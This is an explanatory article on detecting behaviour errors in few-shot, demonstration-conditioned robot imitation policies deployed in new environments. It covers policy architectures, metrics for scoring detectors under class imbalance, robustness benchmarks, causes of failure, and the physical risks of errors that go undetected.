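# Detecting behaviour errors in few-shot imitation policies for robots in new environments

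## Few-shot imitation, behaviour errors and how a detector is scored

A company trains a home robot in purpose-built rooms and then sells it. The new owner shows the robot five times how to put a mug into one of two bowls on the kitchen table. The robot picks up the mug, carries it smoothly across the table and puts it in the other bowl. Nothing falls or breaks, and a recording of the attempt would look very much like a recording of a correct one.

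In robotics, a policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into its next action. This robot runs a few-shot imitation policy, which attempts a task in an unfamiliar place after a handful of demonstrations. *AED* (Yeh, Hung and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar home robot as its working scenario for detecting such mistakes, and lists the mug in the wrong bowl as one of the errors in a simulated pick-and-place task. In the paper's terms, the company's rooms are base environments and the owner's kitchen is a novel environment. The task is the same in both, but the backgrounds and the objects the robot handles are different. An error detector is a second model that follows the robot's attempt as it happens and scores how likely it is that something has gone wrong.

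Imitation learning is the family of methods in which a machine learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Its plainest form is behaviour cloning: record what an expert saw and did at each moment, then train a neural network to produce the expert's action when it receives the expert's observation. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

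where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the expert's action. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. Some systems use the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action instead.

A policy cloned in this way has one task built into its weights. An engineer can teach it a new task by fine-tuning it, which means changing the weights through further training on examples of that task. Another approach leaves the weights alone and supplies the demonstrations as an extra input alongside the camera image. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey this second approach in *In-Context Learning for Robots* and trace one of its roots to one-shot imitation, in which a network trained on pairs of executions of the same task learned to use one execution to determine the actions in the other. They caution that "one-shot" refers only to the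 amount of demonstration, since some one-shot methods use a single demonstration to update the weights. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combines the two approaches by adapting the weights and then supplying a complete demonstration as input during execution.

The policies that matter most here are demonstration-conditioned, meaning they take the demonstrations as input at run time. Much of the recent literature calls this approach "in-context imitation learning". *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) lists half a dozen such methods, and *ContextFlow* (2026) reports that its method matches large fine-tuned robot models on unseen configurations without fine-tuning.

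### Inside a demonstration-conditioned policy

Yeh and colleagues describe a common architecture with three parts. The first is an image encoder, a network that compresses each camera frame into a short vector. Their implementation uses frames with colour and depth, and encodes each as 256 numbers. The encoder processes frames from both the current attempt and the demonstrations.

The second part, the task-embedding network, condenses the demonstrations into one vector that stands for what they ask the robot to do. A crude version keeps only the first and last frame of each demonstration and averages the results. More elaborate versions use attention, a mechanism that weights each demonstration frame by its relevance to the robot's present situation. The third part, the actor, receives the encoded history of the attempt together with the task embedding and outputs an action. Written out,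 the policy is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, \mathcal{D}), \qquad h_t = (o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ for the demonstrations and $h_t$ for everything the cameras have recorded so far. The history is there because a single image gives only partial information about the state of the scene.

This layout suggests how the robot can grasp and carry the mug competently but take it to the wrong bowl. The choice of bowl has to pass through the task embedding, so the actor can aim for the wrong one if that vector fails to separate the two bowls. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on adding visual reasoning to such policies, describes a related ambiguity in cluttered scenes, where the same actions can fit several task objectives and a policy that only matches actions may therefore miss the intent behind them.

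The expert and the robot may have different bodies, so recorded motion does not transfer directly. A human hand and a two-fingered gripper, for example, cannot follow the same path in the same way. *DemoDiffusion* (2025) tested ways of handling this on eight real manipulation tasks. Converting a person's hand motion straight into robot motion succeeded 52.5% of the time. Correcting the converted motion with a pre-trained robot policy raised that to 83.8%, while the pre-trained policy alone succeeded 13.8% of the time. A demonstration-conditioned policy has to learn the conversion implicitly. Yeh and colleagues therefore take the actions for cloning from the robot's own successful attempts and pair them with the expert's demonstrations of the same task. This works in base environments, where the company controls everything, but in the kitchen only the demonstrations are available.

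One demonstration may also last twice as long as another, and the robot moves at its own pace, so frame 40 of the attempt may not correspond to frame 40 of any demonstration. The task-embedding network must handle sequences of different lengths, either by padding them to a fixed length or by using attention. A detector that compares the attempt with the demonstrations must also account for differences in timing, so it cannot just look for the first frame at which the two diverge.

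Much of the recent work on detectors concerns a related type of controller, the vision-language-action model. This is a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to actions, so the sentence "put the mug in the left bowl" replaces the five demonstrations used for the owner's robot. Many of these models predict an action chunk, which is a short run of future actions, and execute only the beginning of it before using new images to predict again. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compares three widely used examples. The model π0 predicts 50 actions and executes the first 5, while its variant π0-FAST predicts 10 and also executes 5. OpenVLA predicts and executes one action at a time. A detector that reads a chunk before the robot moves has information about the policy's next actions that camera images alone cannot provide.

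### Errors, failures and what is visible at the time

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded frame by frame. A behaviour error is a state within a rollout that departs from what the demonstrations intend, such as the gripper moving towards the wrong bowl. A task failure means that the rollout as a whole did not achieve the task. The two often occur together, but they are labelled separately because an error occurs at a particular point in the rollout, while failure is judged only at the end.

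A failed rollout usually contains a good deal of correct behaviour. The owner's robot reached for the mug, grasped it and lifted it correctly, and went wrong only afterwards. Ma and colleagues went through rollouts frame by frame to mark the failure onset, which they define as the first moment when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards the goal. Everything before that point is normal. A successful rollout can also contain an error, as when a gripper misses the mug, backs off and grasps it on the second try.

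A detector at work has neither the verdict nor the rest of the recording. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) sets this out formally. At time $t$ the monitor has the observations and actions up to $t$, which it turns into a single score $s(\tau_t)$, and the alarm goes off at the first moment the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

If the score never exceeds the threshold, $T_\delta$ is infinite and the robot continues. Yeh and colleagues stress that in a novel environment the detector has only the current rollout and the few demonstrations, with no record of earlier attempts there. Waiting would make the judgement easier, because a mug at rest in the wrong bowl is better evidence than an arm that has begun to drift sideways, but the detector would then catch the error only after it had happened.

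### Counting alarms

Researchers mostly test detectors on recordings. They run the policy, label each rollout a success or a failure, and then feed the recordings to the detector one frame at a time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the usual scoring method. If the policy fails, an alarm at any point in the rollout counts as a true positive, and no alarm counts as a false negative. If the policy succeeds, an alarm at any point counts as a false positive, and no alarm counts as a true negative.

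Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts and 20 of them fail. The detector raises an alarm in 16 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes. Four measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | What share of the failures set off an alarm? | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | What share of the successes set off an alarm? | 8/80 = 0.10 |
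| Precision | What share of the alarms were right? | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of the rates for failures and successes judged correctly? | (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 |

When successes are four times as common as failures and a detector catches 80% of failures, a false alarm rate of 10% means that a third of the alarms are false. An owner who gets up to check on the robot after each alarm notices how many alarms are false, but not what fraction of successful runs trigger one.

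Plain accuracy, the share of all rollouts judged correctly, would be 88 out of 100. It is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 80 out of 100. Balanced accuracy would give that detector 0.5, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports it when successes and failures are unevenly represented. *ReAP* (2026) also uses it, as one of three metrics for a monitor that predicts risk from the robot's planned actions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports it alongside a version that weights each class by its frequency, on the grounds that a deployed robot will encounter the classes in those proportions.

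None of the four measures accounts for when the detector raises its alarm. If the robot puts the mug in the wrong bowl at second 12 and the detector raised its alarm at second 1, while the arm was still moving correctly towards the mug, the rollout counts as a true positive. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They score whole rollouts because novel environments lack frame-by-frame labels, and they checked timing separately on a small subset that they annotated by hand. A common remedy is time-weighted accuracy, which gives a correct alarm more credit the earlier it comes in the rollout. This addresses late alarms, but it also gives more credit to an alarm that came before the error by luck than to one raised when the error occurred. Distinguishing a prediction from a lucky alarm requires labels that mark when the error begins, like those of Ma and colleagues.

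Rollout length can also affect a detector's score. An alarm at any frame counts, so the highest-scoring frame determines whether a rollout is flagged. A robot that never reaches its goal may keep trying until time runs out, while the recording of a success can stop at the goal. The longer recording gives a detector with noisy scores more chances to raise an alarm, which may explain some of its apparent skill. Recordings also cannot show whether stopping the robot would have helped. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that monitors should be evaluated together with the interventions they trigger.

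### Scores that cover every threshold

The figures in the table are for one threshold. A lower threshold might catch 19 of the 20 failures but raise 30 false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless stop. To compare detectors before that is settled, researchers try every threshold and summarise the results as an area under a curve.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and a random one has 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, and the area under it is AUPRC.

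For AUPRC the score of a random detector is not fixed. Suppose a detector ignores the robot altogether and raises an alarm in a share $q$ of rollouts, chosen by lot. With $P$ failures and $N$ successes it will on average make $qP$ correct alarms and $qN$ false ones, so that its precision is

$$\frac{qP}{qP + qN} = \frac{P}{P+N}.$$

The $q$ cancels, so precision equals the share of rollouts that fail at every threshold. The curve is therefore a flat line at that height, and the area under it is the same number. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this as the general baseline for the measure. The baseline is 0.20 in the example above and 0.90 for a policy that fails nine times in ten. With the second policy, a detector can score an AUPRC of 0.90 without being able to tell failures from successes.

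On the same ten simulated tasks, the three vision-language-action models that Ma and colleagues tested succeeded in 81.4%, 61.4% and 53.8% of rollouts, so random alarms would have an AUPRC of about 0.19 on the first model and 0.46 on the last. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) scored random predictions with the common metrics at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. AUPRC again rose as positives became more common, while AUROC stayed centred on 0.5. At the extreme ratios, however, AUROC varied widely between runs and could reach about 0.75 by chance. A high AUROC based on very few failures, or very few successes, therefore deserves some suspicion.

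A detector's AUPRC can mislead unless it is compared with the policy's failure rate, which is roughly the AUPRC that random alarms would score. Yeh and colleagues tested one detector, which measures how far the current camera frame lies from the average of the demonstration frames, on the same policy in two tasks. On the first task, closing a drawer, the policy succeeded 91% of the time, and the detector scored an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.26. Random alarms would score an AUPRC of about 0.09 there, so the detector was modestly better than chance. On the second, tidying an object under a shelf, the policy succeeded only 12% of the time, and the detector scored an AUROC of 0.26 and an AUPRC of 0.89. That AUPRC is much higher, but it is about what random alarms would score when 88% of rollouts fail, and the AUROC shows that the detector did worse than chance, ranking successes above failures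 most of the time.

Yeh and colleagues nevertheless call AUPRC the more meaningful of their two metrics, because it is "less affected by the class imbalance of outcomes". Their own table is hard to square with that. The belief is widespread, and McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute it. They show that the two areas are close relatives:

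$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - \frac{N}{P+N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

Here FPR is the false alarm rate, and the average is over thresholds $t$ set at the scores of the failed rollouts. The formulas differ by the factor $N/(P+N)$, the share of rollouts that succeed, which depends on the policy, not the detector. They also differ by a division by the rate at which the detector raises alarms, true or false. This division gives extra weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where alarms are rare.

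Detectors can be compared by AUPRC when they are tested on the same rollouts, because they all have the same baseline. AUPRC values for different policies, or for one policy on different tasks, are comparable only if the failure rate is reported with them.

Precision at a single threshold shifts in the same way, as the counts below illustrate. *OGAM* (2026) tested one monitor on four vision-language-action models, running each model for 130 rollouts on reworded versions of the same ten instructions. The rewording lowered some models' performance far more than others'. The last column is calculated from the counts.

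| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 | 95% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 | 89% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 | 72% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 | 69% |

The false alarm rate stays between 3% and 5%. On π0.5, the monitor caught every failure, but almost a third of its stops interrupted a robot that was about to succeed. On OpenVLA, it missed nine failures, and one in twenty of its stops was a false alarm. The difference comes almost entirely from how often each policy fails. With the same detector, a larger share of stops should therefore be false alarms when the robot fails less often.

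Correcting any ranking mistake improves AUROC by the same amount, but AUPRC improves most when the mistake is among the highest scores, where the detector is already close to raising an alarm. When a missed failure is much worse than a needless stop, as it can be for a robot working near people, McDermott and colleagues argue that an evaluation should favour corrections among the low scores, where the missed failures are, rather than the high scores that AUPRC favours.

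## Why few-shot policies go wrong in new settings

The owner's robot handled mugs well in the company's rooms, but it may choose the wrong bowl in the kitchen for several different reasons. The image encoder may produce misleading numbers because the room looks unfamiliar. The policy may have learned to rely on a cue, such as the bowl's position, that is no longer reliable. The task embedding may fail to separate the two bowls. Other attempts fail because a small error moves the arm to a position no training example covered, or because the robot has the right plan but closes its gripper a centimetre off. Several of these problems can occur in one attempt, and a success rate rarely shows which one caused the failure.

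### Unfamiliar images

An encoder learns from its training images which visual patterns to keep. Training does not constrain the encoder's output for a countertop or lamp unlike any in those images, so the actor may receive a vector it never learned to act on. To keep their encoder from fitting the base environments too closely, Yeh and colleagues added a dropout layer, which blanks out random parts of the encoder's output during training.

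Researchers can measure the effect by changing only one feature of a scene. Most such tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks on which the better vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. Like the owner's robot, these models depend on an image encoder.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models trained on LIBERO, varying seven factors separately: camera position, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, image noise, object layout and the wording of the instruction. The benchmark has 10,030 variants of the original tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), its official rules allow training only on the standard demonstrations. *RoboSeed* (2026) has since run a newer model, ABot-M0, on every variant, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) each report benchmark results for their own methods.

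| Model and source | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Fei and colleagues | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% |
| π0, Fei and colleagues | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| ABot-M0, *RoboSeed* | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| MCF-Proto, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7% | 66.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
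| ΔWAM, *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

On the original tasks, the first three models succeeded 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.1% of the time. The newer models handle changes in background well and changes in lighting fairly well, but they still fail in about a third of attempts when the camera is moved. An overall score can hide this weakness. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks fourth of fourteen on the whole benchmark but succeeds in only 9.8% of the variants with a moved camera. Comparisons between the columns need some care because, as *RoboSeed* points out, the categories differ in difficulty. For example, a large camera movement is a harder test than slightly dimmer lighting.

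*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* suggests why the camera matters so much. When a policy outputs movements in world coordinates, similar intended movements can require very different numbers once the viewpoint or the arm's pose has changed. The policy keeps applying the mapping it learned from images to numbers, even when that mapping no longer fits the images.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps when the main camera's view changes. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without a wrist camera. When they replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both images black, success fell almost to zero. Some of the apparent tolerance of new lighting therefore comes from the wrist camera's close-up view, which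 the lighting barely affects.

In a test on a real robot, new lighting caused more failures than a new background, although lighting looks like a minor problem in the table. *RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built a demonstration-conditioned policy and trained it to sort pens, tea bags and toy cars into a rack. It succeeded in 90% of 50 trials in the standard scene, 76% with a new tabletop background and 46% under new lighting. The four other policies tested also did worse under the new lighting than with the new background. The test used only one change of each kind, so it does not establish which is harder in general, but it is a reason to be cautious about lighting results from simulation.

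The size of the change matters as well as its kind. When Yeh and colleagues shifted the camera slightly away from the table in a simulated button-pressing task, the success rate of one few-shot policy fell only from 80.0% to 78.3%.

A new kitchen usually changes several factors at once. To test whether two changes interact, Fei and colleagues use a covariance that equals zero when

$$s_{11}\,s_{00} = s_{10}\,s_{01},$$

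where $s_{00}$ is the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. For OpenVLA-OFT with a moved camera and a new starting pose, this gives $s_{11} = 0.597 \times 0.372 / 0.971 \approx 0.23$. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time in familiar conditions would drop to about 23% even if the two changes did not make each other worse.

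The measured drop in success can be much smaller when the camera stays in the same place. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) tested a robustness-focused training method on three real manipulation tasks. Average success fell from 84.4% to 72.2% with a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and objects in random positions.

### Cues that stop working

In behaviour cloning, a policy lowers its loss by predicting the expert's action, whatever information it uses to do so. Suppose the target bowl was on the left in every training scene. One policy works out the target from the demonstrations, and another always goes left. Both give the same probability to the expert's action at every step, so they have the same loss, and training cannot favour the one the company wants. They behave differently only after someone swaps the bowls.

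De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. Their example was a cloned driving policy whose camera view included the dashboard. A dashboard light came on whenever the driver braked, so the policy learned to brake when the light was on. It drove worse than a policy whose view excluded the dashboard.

Fei and colleagues found similar shortcuts in current robot models. They separated layout changes that added distracting objects from those that moved the target. For five of the models, including π0, the extra objects reduced performance only slightly, while moving the target caused a large drop. They conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually stood. When they deleted the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and significantly worse only on long tasks.

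The most telling test changed the target object. The scene contained both alphabet soup and tomato sauce, and the instruction, which had always named the soup, now named the sauce. Success fell almost to zero. In the recordings, the robot tended to carry out the original task, reaching for the soup as it had in training, which would have looked correct to anyone who did not know the instruction.

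Replaying memorised movements can also raise benchmark scores. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) is designed to test more than memorisation, but *RageVLA* (2026) points out that two of its categories leave both the layout and the task unchanged, so a model that replays its training movements still scores highly on them. The categories that move objects or change the task are the ones that separate the models. *RageVLA* also tests for replay in its own policy, which receives object positions as an input, by changing those positions while keeping the original layouts and images. The policy followed the changed positions and failed, whereas a memorised movement would have succeeded.

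A demonstration-conditioned policy can fail in the same way if it neglects its demonstrations. Ma, Yuan and colleagues found that the base model behind RoboDemo succeeded 62.0% of the time on five tasks from its training set without any demonstration. Adding a human demonstration raised success to 68.5% or 71.5%, depending on how the policy stored it. The instruction and the scene were already enough for most of the successes. Training on such tasks may therefore do little to make a policy use the details of its demonstrations, and the resulting errors would appear only when the demonstration alone identifies the target.

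### Misread demonstrations

Even a policy that uses its demonstrations can lose important detail when it compresses them into a task embedding. Yeh and colleagues compared three ways of compressing demonstrations by re-implementing three published policies with the same image encoder and actor designs, so that the policies differed mainly in their task-embedding networks.

NaiveDC is the crude method mentioned earlier, which keeps only the first and last frames. If $f$ is the encoder and $d_{i,1}, \dots, d_{i,T_i}$ are the frames of demonstration $i$, its embedding is

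$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(d_{i,1});\, f(d_{i,T_i})\right],$$

with the square brackets joining two vectors of 256 numbers into one of 512. This vector stays the same throughout the attempt and contains nothing about what happened between the two frames.

DCT first uses attention to combine the demonstrations at each time step, then uses it again to weight the result by its relevance to the robot's current attempt. This works well if the demonstrations run at the same pace. But if one person grasps the mug at frame 40 and another is already carrying it by then, DCT combines two different stages of the task.

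SCAN handles each demonstration separately. It compares the current attempt with every frame, gives the informative frames more weight, and averages over the demonstrations only at the end. In outline,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\alpha_{ij}(t)\, f(d_{i,j}), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(t) = 1,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}(t)$ is the weight of frame $j$ at time $t$. A slow demonstration and a fast one can both contribute the moment of the grasp, wherever it occurs in each.

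The next table gives their average success rates in simulated rooms not used in training, each followed by the standard deviation across rooms.

| Task (stages) | NaiveDC | DCT | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer (1) | 91.11 ± 20.85% | 80.56 ± 26.71% | 88.33 ± 13.94% |
| Press a button (1) | 51.94 ± 18.79% | 80.56 ± 11.65% | 75.56 ± 12.68% |
| Put a mug in a bowl (2) | 55.00 ± 24.98% | 64.05 ± 19.77% | 71.19 ± 15.38% |
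| Move a glass of water (2) | 42.25 ± 34.04% | 88.00 ± 14.87% | 58.25 ± 20.33% |
| Tidy an object under a shelf (3) | 12.20 ± 13.93% | 79.00 ± 9.27% | 66.60 ± 23.18% |
| Box a cube and shelve the box (3) | 8.89 ± 9.21% | 29.17 ± 9.46% | 58.89 ± 10.87% |
| Pack a product in a factory (4) | 45.42 ± 30.92% | 88.75 ± 7.11% | 63.75 ± 33.11% |

NaiveDC is the best of the three at closing a drawer, where the first and last frames contain nearly everything the robot needs. It does worst on Back to Box, in which the robot puts a cube into a box and then pushes the box under a shelf, a sequence that two frames represent poorly. Its results do not always worsen as stages are added, though, since it scores 45.42% on the four-stage factory task. Yeh and colleagues find that DCT does best when the demonstrations line up well in time, and SCAN does best when their timing varies.

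They also gave the policies flawed demonstrations of the button task, in which the demonstrator missed on the first try and pressed the button on the second. NaiveDC's success rate barely changed, from 51.94% to 51.67%, as one would expect of a policy that ignores the middle of a demonstration. DCT's fell by about 3 percentage points and SCAN's by about 6. Each figure comes from 360 attempts, so differences this small could partly be chance, but their order fits how the three policies process demonstrations.

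Each policy made 20 attempts in each room, so its success rate would vary between rooms by chance alone. If a policy had the same true success rate $p$ in every room, the expected standard deviation across rooms would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$. For DCT on the factory task, this is 7.1 points, exactly what Yeh and colleagues observed. For SCAN on the same task, chance would account for about 11 points, but the observed standard deviation was 33.

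SCAN must therefore have done far worse in some of the twelve factory settings than in others, while DCT did about equally well in all twelve. Yeh and colleagues attribute large spreads to differences such as object size and awkward destinations. Whether such a difference matters evidently also depends on the policy. A robot with an average of 64% could nearly always work in a buyer's kitchen, or it could mostly fail there.

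All these results are for tasks that the policies had practised in other rooms. When the task is new, the demonstrations have to supply much more information. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this case using videos of people as the demonstrations. A robot watches a video and then attempts the task at one of four levels. At L0 the scene is the same as in the video, at L1 the objects have moved, at L2 they look different, and at L3 the robot has to reach the goal with a different kind of object, for example by filling a cup from a tap instead of a teapot.

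One study trained fifteen versions of nine models and tried them on five new tasks without further training. The best success rate was 13% in simulation and 29% on real robots, where people judged the outcome. On five familiar tasks, the best model in simulation succeeded 81% of the time. The new tasks were simpler than the familiar ones, so difficulty does not explain the gap.

RoboDemo had the same problem. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on five of them but 11.5% on five new ones, although it received a relevant human demonstration each time. Its rival Zero-WAM reached 22.0% on the new tasks, which Ma, Yuan and colleagues attribute in part to extensive earlier training on paired human and robot videos. RoboDemo's 11.5% also overstates how broadly it generalised, because 19 of its 23 successes in 200 attempts came from one task, folding a box. On the other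 four tasks, it succeeded in 4 of 160 attempts.

A robot may also understand the video but fail because it lacks the movements to carry out the task. Ten robot demonstrations per new task helped most models a great deal. In simulation, GR00T-N1.6 went from 3% to 67% after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. But these demonstrations both show the task unambiguously and provide practice in the movements, so the improvement doesn't establish whether the model had lacked understanding or the necessary movements.

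Zhou and colleagues found the clearest difficulty at L3, where fine-tuned models on real robots averaged 29%, compared with 39% to 42% at the easier levels. About two thirds of the fall from L2 to L3 comes from one of the four models, XSkill, which dropped from 56% to 29%, while the other three had lower scores at L2 and so less room to fall.

### Small errors that grow

Expert demonstrations mostly stay on course, so the policy is trained on few examples of how to recover after drifting off it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* lists compounding errors and changed conditions among the main threats to a deployed robot.

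A simple model shows how quickly they can build up. Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as its surroundings are familiar, and that a single mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too. Over $T$ steps the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2},$$

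where the approximation holds if mistakes are rare over the whole attempt. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the exact sum is about 37. A policy that recovered immediately from every mistake would on average get one step wrong. Real policies fall between the two, since they recover from some mistakes.

The tests with a new starting pose come close to measuring what happens after such a mistake. They keep the scene and task the same but start the arm in a pose that training did not cover. Under this change, π0 fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. The arm may drift less in ordinary use than these tests move it, and ΔWAM's 96.2% suggests that imitation learning does not make the weakness inevitable.

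A policy that follows demonstrations has a further difficulty after a slip, because the demonstration describes how the task should progress and the robot is no longer where the demonstration would have it. RoboDemo, by Ma, Yuan and colleagues, is designed to handle this with two separate memories. It writes the demonstration into the first before the attempt begins and does not change it afterwards. After each completed step, it updates the second with the new camera image, the arm's state and the action it took. To choose an action, the policy reads the demonstration memory first, then revises the result using the record of its own progress.

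On five familiar tasks, the policy succeeded 71.5% of the time with only a memory of the demonstration. Adding a record of its progress to the same memory raised this only to 73.0%, possibly because new observations interfered with the stored demonstration. With separate memories for the two, the policy succeeded 82.0% of the time when it read them in parallel and 89.5% when it read them in sequence. The gain is indirect evidence that the policy had been losing track of its progress, though extra memory could also help in other ways.

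Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, because expert demonstrations show where behaviour succeeds but not where it starts to fail. They let the policy practise in a simulated copy of the workspace, record the stage at which each attempt fails, and train the policy to avoid the actions that led to the failure. With π0.5, a successor to π0, this beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 3.3 percentage points in familiar conditions and 4.4 in unfamiliar ones. They emphasise that the advantage is larger in unfamiliar conditions, but with 90 attempts per condition, the margins amount to three and four successes.

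### A sound plan with a poor grip

The robot may identify the right bowl, take a sensible path and still fail because it holds the mug badly. Tasks vary widely in how much precision they require. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, placing a block on a coaster required accuracy to within centimetres, while plugging a connector into a socket left about 3 millimetres of clearance.

They distinguish a failed grasp, an object dropped on the way and a misaligned placement, on the grounds that each needs a different correction. To find where an attempt went wrong, they divide the task into ordered phases and compute its progress as

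$$\Phi(s) = W_{z-1} + w_z\,\phi_z(s),$$

where $z$ is the current phase, $w_z$ its share of the whole task, $W_{z-1}$ the total share of the phases already completed, and $\phi_z(s)$ a number from 0 to 1 for progress within the current one. With four equal phases for reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, a robot that drops the mug halfway through carrying it gets $0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$. The calculation needs the exact positions of the gripper and the objects, which a simulator can supply and a kitchen cannot.

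Zhou and colleagues measured something similar by counting completed phases as well as completed tasks. On the familiar tasks in simulation, GR00T-N1.6 completed 81% of the phases on average but only 51% of the attempts. The best model, a version of the ACT policy, completed 93% of phases and 81% of attempts. A bad grip can make an attempt fail near the end, but choosing the wrong target would produce the same pattern in these figures.

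Simulators can also hide this kind of error. Some robot benchmarks attach an object to the gripper as soon as the robot grasps it, so the object cannot fall. Yeh and colleagues left gravity and friction on throughout, and in their tasks a jerky movement can shake an object loose.

### What the camera shows

A camera-based detector observes only an error's effect on the scene, not its cause. Yeh and colleagues list the possible errors in each of their tasks, and these fall into three groups according to how easily a camera reveals them.

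| What the camera shows | Examples | Likely origins |
|---|---|---|
| The error is visible at once | The mug stays on the table after a grasp; an object falls on the way | Poor grip, growing errors |
| The error is visible only by comparison with the demonstrations | The mug is in the other bowl; the robot has closed the wrong drawer | Misread demonstrations, a misleading cue |
| The error is hardly visible | The drawer has a small gap; the button is not fully down; a few drops of water have spilled | Slightly inaccurate movement |

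The first group resembles the events that video surveillance systems detect, such as a cyclist suddenly appearing on a pavement. A detector can learn to recognise a falling mug without knowing the task, although its encoder may still work poorly in an unfamiliar room.

When the robot uses the wrong bowl, the attempt is a mistake only because the owner intended the other one, so a detector without access to the demonstrations cannot tell it from a correct attempt. If the detector uses the policy's own task embedding, and that embedding has confused the two bowls, the detector may confuse them too.

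The drawer is difficult because the images have low resolution. The policies of Yeh and colleagues receive images 160 pixels wide. If an image covers 1.2 metres of the room, each pixel spans 7.5 millimetres, so a 5-millimetre gap is narrower than one pixel. Yeh and colleagues' detector did comparatively poorly when two of the three policies left a drawer almost closed.

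## What an undetected error can do to people and equipment

An error such as putting a mug in the wrong bowl is harmless in itself. Harm usually comes from what the robot does next, because its policy continues as if the last step had succeeded. Yeh and colleagues list spilling a glass of water on the way to its coaster among the errors in their simulated tasks. If the gripper closes too near the rim, the glass may tip as the arm lifts it, and the robot may then carry it over a laptop or drop it at someone's feet.

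If the policy chooses the wrong target, the arm moves somewhere the owner does not expect. An owner who has shown the robot the left bowl five times may well rest a hand beside the right one. If the arm then reaches for the right bowl, it can hit the hand or trap it against the table.

Trapping is dangerous because of how many robot arms follow commands. The policy supplies a position, and the motors push harder the further the arm is from it. In the simplest case the force on an obstacle is

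$$F = k\,(x_{\text{commanded}} - x_{\text{actual}}),$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the controller. Take 2,000 newtons per metre as an illustration. If the arm meets a hand and the policy goes on commanding motion at 0.25 m/s, then half a second later the commanded position is 12.5 cm past the hand. The arm is now pressing with 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25 kg sack, unless the motors reach their limit or a safety system steps in first. If the obstacle is a jammed drawer, the same force can damage the drawer or the robot's gears. Had the commanded position stopped advancing at the moment of contact, the force would not have built up.

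A cloned policy has no built-in mechanism for stopping when a task goes wrong. It produces an action for every observation, and a high probability for that action means only that an expert would probably have done the same in a similar-looking scene, not that the task is going well. A policy that has failed to grasp the mug can therefore move the empty gripper to the bowl and open the gripper there, giving each of these actions a high probability.

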